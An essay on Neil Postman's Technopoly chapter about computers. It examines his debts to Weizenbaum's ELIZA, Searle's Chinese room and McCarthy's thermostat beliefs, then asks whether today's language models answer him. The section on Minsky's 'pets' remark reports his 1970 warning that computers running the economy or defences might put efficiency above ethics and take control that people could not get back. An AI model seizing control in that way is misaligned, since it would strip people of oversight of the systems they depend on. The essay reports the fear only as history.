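# Neil Postman on computers and machine thinking: the chapter "The Ideology of Machines: Computer Technology"

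## The chapter and its debt to Joseph Weizenbaum

"The Ideology of Machines: Computer Technology" is the seventh chapter of Neil Postman's *Technopoly* (1992), a book about the power of technology over American culture. In the chapter (pages 107 to 122 of the paperback), Postman argues that computers cannot understand or feel, that people now talk about themselves as if they were computers and about computers as if they were people, and that such talk lets people deny responsibility for their decisions. Postman was not a computer scientist, and his chief authority in the field was Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Weizenbaum wrote one of the most famous programs of the 1960s and later a book warning against what some of his colleagues hoped to do with computers.

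Postman chaired the Department of Communication Arts and Sciences at New York University. For ten years he edited *Et Cetera*, the journal of General Semantics, a school of thought about how words shape thinking, and he was still concerned with language when he wrote about machines. He was already criticising computers in October 1990, when he gave the German Informatics Society in Stuttgart a speech titled *Informing Ourselves to Death*.

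*Technopoly* opens with a story from Plato. The god Theuth offers King Thamus of Egypt the invention of writing, and Thamus objects that it will give pupils a reputation for wisdom without the reality. Postman thinks Thamus was wrong to see only the harm in writing, since every technology brings both burdens and benefits. But he thinks the king was right that a technology is never neutral, because its form largely determines how people use it, whatever they intend. It also changes the meaning of old words, such as "memory" and "intelligence", without anyone announcing it. Postman uses "technopoly" for a culture that has stopped negotiating over such changes and looks to technology for its authority, satisfactions and orders.

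Postman defines ideology as a set of assumptions "of which we are barely conscious" but which direct how we make sense of the world. The ideology of a machine is then whatever its use encourages people to assume about themselves and everything else. In the previous chapter he applied the idea to medicine, where he thought instruments had changed what doctors attend to and how they see a patient. Here he applies it to the computer, which is much harder to characterize.

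### The chapter in outline

Postman begins by explaining why it is hard to say which ideas computers promote. They have endless uses and sit inside other machines, a property he calls their "universality". A stethoscope, by contrast, has one job, and almost only doctors use it. His examples of computer uses, taken from press cuttings, are computers that help to design water slides, graphics that help jurors remember testimony, and an electronic Bible that finds any word in seconds. He then gives a short history, from Charles Babbage's calculating machines of the 1820s and 1830s to John von Neumann's design of the 1940s, and notes that "computer" used to mean a person who did calculations.

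After a page on the mathematician Alan Turing and on Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, Postman attacks artificial intelligence. Drawing on J. David Bolter's book *Turing's Man*, he argues that the most comprehensive idea the computer conveys is that humans are "information processors". He uses the words of two of the field's founders against them. Marvin Minsky reportedly hoped that intelligent machines might keep us as pets, and John McCarthy held that even a thermostat can have beliefs. Postman calls this "metaphor gone mad" and describes how it develops. People first say that humans are in some respects like machines, then that humans are little else but machines, then that they are machines, and finally that machines are human. He replies that mental life is biological and that machines "cannot feel and, just as important, cannot understand".

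Postman then turns to everyday speech. People talk of "deprogramming" themselves, and when a self-copying program clogged some six thousand computers in November 1988, newspapers wrote of infection, quarantine and vaccines. Postman thinks this vocabulary does damage. If people talk as though computers can fall ill, they will presumably also accept that computers can make decisions, and then no person has to answer for those decisions, which he says bureaucrats find very convenient.

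The last third of the chapter is looser. Postman complains that computers offer much process and little substance, and that they lead people to see every serious problem as a shortage of information. He argues that nuclear war, starvation, broken families and crime have other causes. This is more convincing for broken families than for starvation, because finding out early which harvests have failed is part of the remedy for famine. He closes with a plea for what the writer Paul Goodman called "technological modesty", meaning a sense of the whole and a refusal to claim more for a device than its function warrants. Several of his closing examples concern skills that people may lose: the pilot who no longer knows how to improvise in an emergency, the astronomer who stops making lucky discoveries, and the doctor who cannot diagnose by looking.

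### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA appears on only a few pages of the chapter, but Postman's case against machine understanding relies on it. Weizenbaum built the program at MIT in the mid-1960s. It ran on an IBM 7094 whose time-sharing system let around thirty people work at once from typewriter terminals. A user typed a sentence, and the program typed a response. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they got the original code running again after some sixty years.

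Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program reads the words from left to right and looks up each one in a dictionary of keywords. "You" is a keyword, so the program tries the decomposition rules for that word. One is (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. The sentence fits this rule, which cuts it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then builds the reply by replacing the 3 with the third part. The typewriter prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU.

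The procedure doesn't depend on what "hate" means, so a nonsense word in its place would produce an equally smooth reply. If the sentence had ended at "hate", the rule would have failed because it requires a "me", and the program would have tried the next rule. When the program finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content or returns to something from earlier in the conversation. Some keywords outrank others, so a revealing word like "everybody" takes priority over a common one like "I". Weizenbaum compared the program to a foreigner with a good ear who understands only the words "I am" and, wishing to seem sympathetic, replies "How long have you been" and repeats the rest of the speaker's sentence.

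The keywords and rules were in a separate file, the script, and ELIZA could run different scripts. The famous one, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to do most of the talking. The choice was shrewd because it led users to supply the knowledge that the program lacked. Weizenbaum pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that a patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats.

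Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the DOCTOR program and knew what it was, yet after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. The essay *The Limits of Computation* quotes a passage from his 1976 book in which he recalled being startled at "how quickly and how very deeply" people became emotionally involved with the program. Some practising psychiatrists thought DOCTOR could grow into a nearly automatic form of therapy. Weizenbaum, quoted in Asia Times, listed this among the shocks the program gave him.

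### Three slips

Postman tells the story fairly but makes three errors. One is his claim that ELIZA "showed how easy it was to meet Turing's test for intelligence". In that test, which Turing proposed in 1950 as the "imitation game", an interrogator types questions and tries to work out whether a machine or a person is replying. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes Turing's forecast that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Turing's interrogator is trying to catch the machine out, whereas Weizenbaum told new DOCTOR subjects to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, to pretend that they were talking to one, and never to leave the role. When they did leave it, the replies quickly deteriorated.

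Weizenbaum had connected ELIZA with Turing's test before Postman did. He wrote in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and called this "a striking form of Turing's test". But Shrager shows that Weizenbaum went on, in the next sentence, to ask what experimental design would make the test more rigorous. Postman took a research proposal for a result. ELIZA did show how easily a program can impress people who are not trying to unmask it, which is arguably the more useful finding for a book about the effects of machines on people.

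Postman's second slip is in terminology. He writes that Weizenbaum had "in effect, created a Turing machine", apparently meaning a machine that passes Turing's test. But a Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Turing described it in 1936 to settle what step-by-step procedures can and cannot compute, and it has nothing to do with conversation. Postman conflates the two when he says that in 1936 Turing showed how a machine could behave like a problem-solving human being. The mistake does not affect his argument, though it would have irritated the people he was arguing with.

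Postman also says, without giving a source, that Weizenbaum "eventually pulled the program off the computer network". The network at the time was the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and according to Lane and colleagues the computer that ran the original ELIZA was never on it. A copy in another programming language, Lisp, did spread across the ARPANET. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the company that built the network's core hardware and software, had written it from Weizenbaum's published description, and Weizenbaum had no means of recalling it. Postman may have been thinking of MIT's own time-sharing system, but according to the early record Weizenbaum was extending his program there. By 1967 he had replaced the first ELIZA with a more capable one, which a colleague was using to teach physics. The story is probably a legend. The second half of Postman's sentence is sounder, since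 the reactions to DOCTOR did help lead Weizenbaum to write his book.

### What Postman took from Weizenbaum

Postman calls Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) "great and indispensable" on his first page. Besides the ELIZA story, he takes three points from it. He credits Weizenbaum with questioning the assumption that computers should do whatever they can do, and cites his view that human intelligence "is not transferable" to machines. He also quotes Weizenbaum's political argument that, if we judge a revolution by the changes it brings to society, "there has been no computer revolution". Postman agrees that computers have mostly strengthened the institutions that bought them. He says that if the printing press was "the gunpowder of the mind", the computer is its talcum powder. A university or court that automates its work, he thinks, becomes more imposing but keeps the defects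 in its assumptions.

Postman shares more with Weizenbaum than his citations show. Weizenbaum had argued that computers merely amplified older pressures towards "an ever more mechanistic image" of man, a phrase that *The Limits of Computation* quotes from his book. Postman likewise grants that the computer did not originate the metaphor of humans as machines, which he also finds in medicine and on the factory floor. As early as 1972, Weizenbaum was also complaining that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which is close to Postman's point about disowned decisions. Postman's plea for modesty also has a counterpart in *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum's (1976) reply to McCarthy's harsh review of the book. There Weizenbaum restated the book's main point, that no single way of seeing the world, whether that of the computer metaphor, of science or of religion,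 is enough to understand it.

### Where they part

Postman judges computers less harshly than Weizenbaum does. According to Postman, Weizenbaum thinks they are ingenious devices for unimportant functions and the computer revolution is "an explosion of nonsense". Postman says that a machine with a thousand uses may yet turn out to matter, and that Weizenbaum's judgment may need amending.

The positions reverse on what machines could become. McCarthy had read the 1976 book as claiming that nobody can make computers reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum denied this and quoted page 210, where he had written, "I see no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" that a computer could in principle attain. He also quoted page 198, where he had called it wrong to argue from our present ignorance that computers can never do something. His narrower claim was that a computer acquires its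 knowledge through a different experience of the world from ours, so its intelligence must remain alien to human intelligence in a certain range of human affairs.

"Not transferable" is a defensible summary of that last claim if it means that a human way of knowing does not carry over into a machine. But Postman goes much further. Within a few lines of naming Weizenbaum, he concludes that artificial intelligence "does not and cannot lead to" a creature that understands. The passages of the 1976 book that Weizenbaum himself picked out to settle the matter do not support this conclusion. Although Postman admired Weizenbaum, he ends up close to the reading that McCarthy had given in a hostile review and that Weizenbaum had rejected.

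Weizenbaum asked what computers ought to do, and he distinguished deciding from choosing. The Social Science Research Council's entry on *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes the distinction: deciding is a matter of computation and can ultimately be programmed, while choosing comes from judgment, which needs qualities such as compassion and wisdom. Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might even be correct. But in a passage reproduced in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that they would still rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

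McCarthy could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what harm it does. He feared that patients who confided in a machine would learn to regard themselves as objects, much as he thought many surgeons come to see everyone as something to cut and sew. He had no data for this and offered it as a belief with which one may disagree. But his objection does not depend on the programs being bad, so better programs would not answer it. Postman, by contrast, mentions the "should" question in a single clause and then bases his case against artificial intelligence on what machines are unable to do, which a sufficiently good machine could disprove.

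Postman and Weizenbaum differ most over the word "understand", and Weizenbaum's 1967 paper is awkward for Postman. In it Weizenbaum considered the requirement that a machine have the same imagery in mind as the speaker before anyone may say it understands a sentence. He thought this too strong, since "by that criterion no human understands any other human". He argued that to be certain someone has understood you, you would have to share that person's entire life, and he concluded that "there can be no total understanding and no absolutely reliable test of understanding". In his view, people understand one another well enough for some purpose, and a machine's understanding must also be relative to a purpose.

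Weizenbaum gave an example from the second ELIZA. A user typed in some geometry, said that the radius of a ball was 10, and asked for the ball's area. The program asked whether it could treat a ball as a circle and, when the user said no, whether it could treat it as a sphere. It then printed the answer. Later the user stated that a globe is a sphere, and the program computed its area without asking questions. Weizenbaum wrote that we feel understood when someone asks us relevant questions and then solves our problem, and that by such criteria his programs "understood what they were being told".

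This treats understanding as the ability to use information correctly for some purpose, whereas Postman treats it as an experience. For him, meaning includes "feelings, experiences, and sensations" that a person may be unable to put into symbols, so by his definition the geometry program understands nothing. Weizenbaum in 1967 would have replied that two people never wholly share such things either, so humans also fall short of a standard based on them.

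Postman could have found the beginnings of an answer in the same paper. Weizenbaum observed there that all human beings share some formative experiences, if only that of being born of a mother, and that this gives any two people some basis for understanding each other. A machine lacks that basis. By 1976 he had developed this idea into the claim that machine intelligence will remain alien in some human affairs. That claim supports the conclusion that a computer will understand grief or jealousy differently from us, and very likely worse. Postman needed a further argument to conclude that a computer "cannot understand" them, and Weizenbaum had not supplied one.

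## Whether a machine can understand: Postman and Searle against McCarthy

Postman took most of that further argument from the philosopher John Searle, but he credits him only once in the chapter, in a note citing page 30 of Searle's book *Minds, Brains and Science* for an exchange about a thermostat. Searle had asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy replied that it had three: that it is too hot in here, that it is too cold, and that it is just right. The book began as BBC radio lectures. In the lecture that includes this exchange, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, Searle (1984) also distinguished simulating a mind from duplicating one and insisted that minds are biological. Postman makes both points within a few lines of the thermostat exchange, without crediting Searle for them.

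### Postman's argument step by step

Postman argues quickly, between pages 111 and 113, and with a good deal of scorn. His steps are roughly these:

1. McCarthy can credit a thermostat with beliefs only by changing what "belief" means. The word no longer refers to an internal state of mind and "means only what someone or something does".
2. McCarthy therefore treats simulating an idea as the same thing as duplicating it. In fact a machine can simulate human mental life in some limited respects but can never duplicate it.
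3. This is because the mind is a biological phenomenon. Humans have a mental life that is unique, "biologically rooted" and intangible.
4. What makes the mind unique is meaning, which is more than putting together symbols whose definitions people share. Meaning also includes feelings, experiences and sensations, and people sometimes cannot put these into symbols at all.
5. A computer has only symbols to work with. Without them it is "merely a pile of junk".
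6. So a computer cannot understand, and artificial intelligence will never lead to a creature that does.

The idea that meaning includes feelings is Postman's own addition. Searle had a different reason for thinking that symbols are not enough.

### The Chinese room

Searle attacked a view he called "strong artificial intelligence", which holds that the mind is to the brain as a program is to computer hardware. He pointed out that anyone who believes this must also believe that a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have thoughts and feelings if it ran the right program.

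His best-known argument against the view is a thought experiment, the Chinese room. In it, you know no Chinese and are locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The rules identify the symbols purely by their shapes. One might tell you to take a "squiggle-squiggle" sign from the first basket and put it next to a "squoggle-squoggle" sign from the second. People outside pass in more symbols, and you follow the rules to pass others back. Unknown to you, they call the symbols they send in "questions" and the ones you send out "answers". The rules are so good, and you become so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell your answers from a native speaker's, but you still don't understand a word of Chinese. If they also asked you in English how old you were, you would answer that too, but you would understand what you were saying.

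You have done everything a computer does when it runs a program, and you still don't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running the program can't by itself give anyone that understanding. He also set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion. A program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form (syntax). Minds have contents (semantics), because a thought is about something, such as Kansas City or a cold beer. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Therefore no program is sufficient by itself to give a system a mind. Better technology would not affect the argument, since Searle grants from the start that the answers are perfect.

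The person in the Chinese room has feelings but still doesn't understand Chinese, because they don't know what the symbols stand for. So even if Searle's argument is sound, it doesn't support Postman's view that machines fail to understand because they have no feelings.

Searle also claims less than Postman about biology. His conclusion about programs follows from his premises about syntax and semantics alone. He then adds that brains cause minds, so anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's. This leaves room for minds of other kinds. If Martians with only green slime in their heads turned out to have mental states, Searle would conclude that the slime had the necessary powers. He also says that a man-made machine with the same structure as a human being could presumably think, and that in one sense we are all machines.

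Postman turns this into a flat "never". In the abstract of *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) said he assumed the brain's causal role to be "an empirical fact". Postman calls the biological character of the mind "the plain fact" and offers no argument for it. Few people would deny that human minds depend on human brains, but Postman needs the stronger claim that only a living brain could produce a mind. Searle's example of Martians illustrates why the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

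### McCarthy's case for the thermostat

Postman seems to have known McCarthy's position only through Searle. Postman's bibliography lists nothing by McCarthy, and a small error in his thermostat quotation suggests that he copied it from Searle's book. McCarthy wrote, "Machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". In the passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* reprints, Searle added the word "even" before the opening quotation mark, whereas Postman has it inside the quotation.

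The sentence comes from McCarthy's (1979) *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, which asks a practical question about when it is correct to ascribe a belief, a want or an intention to a machine. McCarthy proposed that an ascription is legitimate when it conveys the same information about a machine as it would about a human being, and useful when it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it. He thought it most useful for systems whose workings we know only in part. Even an engineer who has the full text of a program usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and simulating the program could take a billion times too long.

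McCarthy's example was the heating in his own house. The upstairs rooms were too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that they were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither did. The downstairs controller had "tried" to turn off the water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. The mental words distinguished possible faults that someone could check without knowing the physics of the thermostat.

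McCarthy wanted to credit mental qualities one at a time. He wrote that machines have "rather varied little minds" and refused to answer objections that a machine has no mental qualities at all "unless it also does X". He thought that love and hate are peculiar to the way humans are motivated, and that a machine will not need them to behave intelligently. He expected that programmers could reproduce them if they wished, but thought humour and the appreciation of beauty would be much harder to model.

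The thermostat was the simplest case McCarthy could find. It turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy wrote B(s, p) for the statement that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For the thermostat, p can be only "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" or "The room is OK", one for each state. He also gave it the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983), a popular version of the paper, adds that the thermostat does not believe it is a thermostat.

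To stop people from crediting anything with any belief they liked, McCarthy proposed a second formula, β(W, M, B), which means that B is a good account of what machine M believes in world W. Under a good account, the machine's beliefs should be reasonably consistent, new beliefs should come from old ones or from observation, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. The account should also contain as few beliefs as possible, which rules out beliefs for stones. McCarthy noted that cars, though more complex than thermostats, are hard to credit with beliefs.

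McCarthy admitted that nobody needs the word "belief" to understand a thermostat and that he had chosen the example partly "as a provocation". In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, his reply to Searle's original article, McCarthy (1980) compared ascribing beliefs to a thermostat to including 0 and 1 in the number system. We wouldn't need numbers if we only had to count nothing or one thing, but a theory of numbers that left out 0 and 1 would be worse.

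The thermostat is still a doubtful case by McCarthy's own test. If we hear that a woman believes the room is too hot, we learn that she might open a window, take off her jumper or complain, and that she knows what a room is. We learn none of this about the thermostat, so the two statements hardly express the same information. McCarthy can answer that both describe a state that tracks the temperature and guides action. It is reasonable to pick out that state, but most people mean much more by "belief", and Postman was entitled to object.

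### Could the rules understand Chinese?

McCarthy answered Searle's thought experiment twice. Critics at Berkeley had already argued that the whole system understands Chinese, and that the person in the room is only part of it. Searle replied by imagining that the person carries out the whole procedure in his head, leaving nothing outside him that could understand Chinese. McCarthy suggested calling this person Mr Hyde and the procedure Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Mr Hyde knows no Chinese, but McCarthy argued that Dr Jekyll does understand it, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met". In Stevenson's story the two men take turns with one body, whereas here Mr Hyde carries out the program that specifies Dr Jekyll.

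McCarthy put the point more plainly in the 1983 article, writing that Searle "makes no distinction" between the hardware (the person) and the process (the set of rules). He held that the rules understand Chinese, and that a program may understand things even if the computer running it does not.

Searle answered in the 1984 lecture that the whole system understands the symbols no better than the person does, because it too has no way of getting from the symbols to what they mean. He thought putting the program inside a robot wouldn't help. Suppose the robot picks up a hamburger, and this sends the symbol for "hamburger" to the person working in its skull. The person receives one more symbol and has no idea what caused it.

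Neither McCarthy nor Searle settles whether a machine can understand. McCarthy doesn't list his "other conditions" in the reply, so it is hard to say what would meet them. Searle has shown only that the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese. To extend this to the whole system, he relies on the premise that syntax is never sufficient for semantics, but a critic who thinks a rich enough system of rules could understand Chinese denies that premise. Searle calls it a conceptual truth and uses the room to illustrate it, so a reader who doubts it has little to go on besides an intuition about the room.

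Postman's remark about duplication draws on another of Searle's comparisons. A computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet and a simulated fire burns down no warehouse, so Searle saw no reason to expect a simulated mind to have thoughts. But some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a computer simulating a pocket calculator gives correct sums. The dispute then depends on whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic, and neither Searle nor Postman shows that it is like rain. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, had already described the popular form of their view, that computers which seem to think are producing "merely a superficial imitation of human intelligence".

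The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about such systems while leaving that question open. As McCarthy summarized him in 1983, we can approach a system in three ways. In the physical stance, we explain it by its parts, such as the springs of an alarm clock. In the design stance, we explain it by its purpose, so we know when the clock will ring without opening it. In the intentional stance, we predict what the system will do from the beliefs and goals we attribute to it, which is most valuable when we have no other way to express what we know. McCarthy's view was very similar, though he was sometimes stricter. He thought Dennett had attributed too much to chess programs, which in his view held beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. Postman could have accepted that the intentional stance helps us predict machines and still denied that they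 understand anything.

### What McCarthy did not say

Postman thinks that McCarthy's remark leads to the proposition that "machines are human beings", the last stage of what he calls a metaphor gone mad, but McCarthy did not hold this view. McCarthy wrote in 1983 that the mental qualities of present machines "are not the same as ours" and that we would probably never want machines too much like us. In 1979 he suggested that a Martian or a machine would need an intellectual structure similar to ours to solve similar problems, but that human motives have many accidental features which nobody would be inclined to build in. He even agreed with Postman about the thermostat, writing that there is no need to say it "understands the concept of 'too cold'", because the concept belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

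The earlier proposition, that humans are machines, is one that Searle accepts in a harmless sense, so it can't be where the madness begins.

Postman is also wrong to say that McCarthy reduced belief to behaviour. McCarthy argued against this, noting that one mental quality can stop another from showing: "I may think you are thick-headed, but politeness may prevent my saying so". He wanted to define beliefs by the internal state of the system, and he thought a strict behaviourist would get nowhere trying to work out how a computer functions. His popular article is less precise. In it he writes that the makers of a cash machine designed it to act as if it knew there was no money in an account. Someone who had read only that article might reasonably interpret McCarthy as Postman did.

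But Postman is right on the point he cares about most. McCarthy's conditions for belief don't require a machine to experience anything. A thermostat meets them if it has a state that tracks the temperature and guides the furnace. If believing something involves an inner life, McCarthy has changed the meaning of the word, and Postman warned at the start of *Technopoly* that new technologies do this to old words. McCarthy at least announced the change and gave reasons for it.

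### Minsky's remark about pets

Postman treats Marvin Minsky less fairly. He quotes him as saying of future machines, "If we are lucky, they will keep us as pets", and attributes this to an "almost hysterical enthusiasm" for artificial intelligence. His source was Morton Hunt's book *The Universe Within* (1982). The remark goes back at least to *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported Minsky's fear that a computer in charge of the economy or nuclear defences might one day put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. "Once the computers got control," Minsky told him, "we might never get it back." We would survive "at their sufferance", and if we were lucky they "might decide to keep us as pets".

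Postman chose this sentence as proof of Minsky's enthusiasm, but in context it is a warning. Minsky went on to say he had told the Pentagon "again and again" that the research was heading into very dangerous country. He was also enthusiastic, and according to the article, he predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years.

The wording changed as people repeated it. "Might decide to" became "will" in the version that Postman took from Hunt. Searle, who quotes the remark just before the thermostat, applied it to "the next generation of computers" and had them keeping us around the house. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001) has Minsky saying in about 1967 that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". Darrach is not a fully reliable source either, since he calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky also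 had a reputation for outrageous remarks. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to use any such remark unless Minsky said it three times.

### Understanding as ability and as experience

Much of the quarrel between Postman and McCarthy arises because McCarthy leaned towards treating understanding as an ability, while Postman's definition of meaning commits him to treating it as an experience. The same difference separated Postman from the Weizenbaum of 1967. McCarthy called the concept of understanding "fundamental and difficult" and suggested that understanding a subject should involve knowing a collection of facts, including general laws from which one can deduce the answers to questions.

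If understanding includes feeling, as Postman defines it, then a machine that feels nothing doesn't understand, however well it performs. But this conclusion follows from his definition alone, so it doesn't show what the machine can do. An unfeeling machine might still translate a letter, find the flaw in a proof or explain a joke. If some of what we mean can't be put into symbols, a machine limited to symbols will miss that part, but Postman gives no reason for concluding that it must miss the rest. Someone who has never felt grief probably misses a great deal about a funeral but very little about a tax return, so how much the missing part matters depends on the subject.

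One of Postman's own examples suggests that understanding is a matter of ability. He says that ELIZA can ask "Why are you worried about your mother?" without knowing what the question means, then concedes that some therapists may not know either, because they ask it routinely and without attention. Such therapists, he says, are "acting like a machine". Yet they are biological creatures with feelings and sensations. They do not grasp why the question matters to this patient. The patient could expose this failure, in a therapist or a machine, by giving an unexpected answer and seeing whether the next question took account of it.

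## Whether today's language models answer Postman

ELIZA would fail that check within a few exchanges, because Weizenbaum wrote its keywords and rules by hand and they covered very little. Nobody writes such rules for a language model. Engineers start with a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and set the strengths at random. They run text through the network and have it predict each next word. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to supply it. A method called backpropagation works backward from the error to calculate whether a slightly higher or lower strength for each connection would have improved the prediction. As the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton explained to the podcast host Yascha Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, each adjustment makes the answer only a tiny bit better, but the largest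 models go through trillions of examples. The journalist Robert Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, recalls assuming then, like most people in the field, that a human would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine. Today's models learn without anyone giving them anything like a dictionary.

Chatbots that use such models now converse, write software and do original mathematics. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had worked on for several weeks, and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison 2026). In August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the inputs at which a certain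 function equals zero. The model did not prove it, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of these inputs that satisfy the hypothesis.

Postman didn't name any task that a machine must fail because it lacks understanding, so successes like these don't refute him by themselves. Most people who still deny that machines understand, or that they feel, rely on one of the reasons that Postman didn't separate.

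### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from words has no way to learn meaning, which they took to be the link between words and something outside language that a speaker wants to convey. They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that is good at spotting patterns taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but in time it can predict how each islander will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander reports an angry bear and asks how to fend it off with some sticks, and the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language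 Models* (2026) locates the breakdown at the point where a good reply has to connect words with circumstances that the octopus cannot observe.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a recent version of the argument. People can check the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" against the world, directly or indirectly. A language model processes the strings "Paris" and "France" inside a "quoted environment" and never connects them to the city or the country. On this view, the people who read the model's output make that connection.

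This argument supports Postman's claim that symbols are not enough, with a better reason than his. It doesn't support his claim about feelings. The octopus has sensations, as does the person in the Chinese room, but it still doesn't understand, because it has no experience of bears.

The octopus story is also a weaker objection to current models than it was in 2020. The octopus could learn only from two people's telegrams, whereas a language model has processed a vast amount of writing, some of it by people who have met bears, and it gives sensible advice about them. Many models also no longer learn from text alone. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pattern of activity inside one model that responds to trains, ferries, bridges and wormholes, whether the user supplies a description or a picture. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects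 the demand for "grounded meaning" as something that linguists' theories impose on language, but concedes that the models "*only* model language". That concession leaves a model's knowledge of bears second-hand, as most people's is, though people have met other animals and held sticks.

### Hinton's argument from prediction

Bender and several colleagues later called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told Mounk that this describes a much cruder technique, in which a program keeps a table of common phrases and offers "chips" after "fish and". He argued that to predict the next word as well as possible, a system has to understand what the speaker is saying. If the text so far is a question and the next word begins the answer, a system that hasn't understood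 the question will predict that word badly, so training for prediction forces the system to understand.

Hinton traces his theory of this understanding to a tiny language model he built in 1985. The abstract of his lecture in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* series describes two accounts of meaning that had seemed to be rivals. In one, a word's meaning is a set of features (a cat is animate, hairy and about the size of a breadbox). In the other, it lies in how the word relates to other words in sentences. The model learned to turn words into features and used interactions between those features to predict the features of the next word. It stored no sentences, yet it correctly completed some it had never seen. Hinton regards today's models as its descendants and thinks they understand language "in much the same way as we do".

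If Hinton is right, almost all of Postman's case against machine understanding fails. Hinton also criticizes McCarthy's school, saying that its attempt to build intelligence out of logic "did not work very well". Postman assumed that a computer works only with symbols, but a network that turns each word into thousands of graded activations is at least an odd example of a symbol-using machine. Searle would not be persuaded, because the machine still handles those activations by rule, and the person in the Chinese room could do the arithmetic too.

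However, the argument shows only that *perfect* prediction would require understanding, and real models predict imperfectly. A network might represent the meaning of a question in some cases and rely on shortcuts in others. Researchers can tell which only by examining the network and its mistakes.

Hinton goes further than this argument supports. In an interview for Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he called the models "beings like us". According to the Chinese excerpts in 听雨 (2026), *Hinton吹哨了*, he believes they are already conscious and thinks nearly everyone is wrong to picture the mind as an inner theatre that only its owner can see. If Hinton is right, Postman was wrong about human feelings as well as about machines. But skill at predicting words is no evidence for Hinton's claim about what consciousness is.

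### Seth on life and consciousness

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends the part of Postman's argument that Hinton dismisses. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and challenges the assumption that computation is enough to produce it. The same program can run on many different computers, but Seth thinks nobody can cleanly separate what a brain does from the living material that does it. He also connects experience with the brain's work of regulating the body and keeping it alive, which a chatbot doesn't need to do.

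Seth's position resembles Postman's, but he claims less. O'Connor, in *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, quotes him as saying that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation", a much weaker claim than O'Connor's title. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical essay on Seth's paper, notes that he remains open to consciousness in machines that are "in some relevant sense alive". Postman wrote of a "plain fact" and "never", whereas Seth offers a hypothesis about which properties of living things matter. The mathematician and philosopher Johannes Kleiner disputes Seth's list in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replying that most of these properties might not be unique to living systems.

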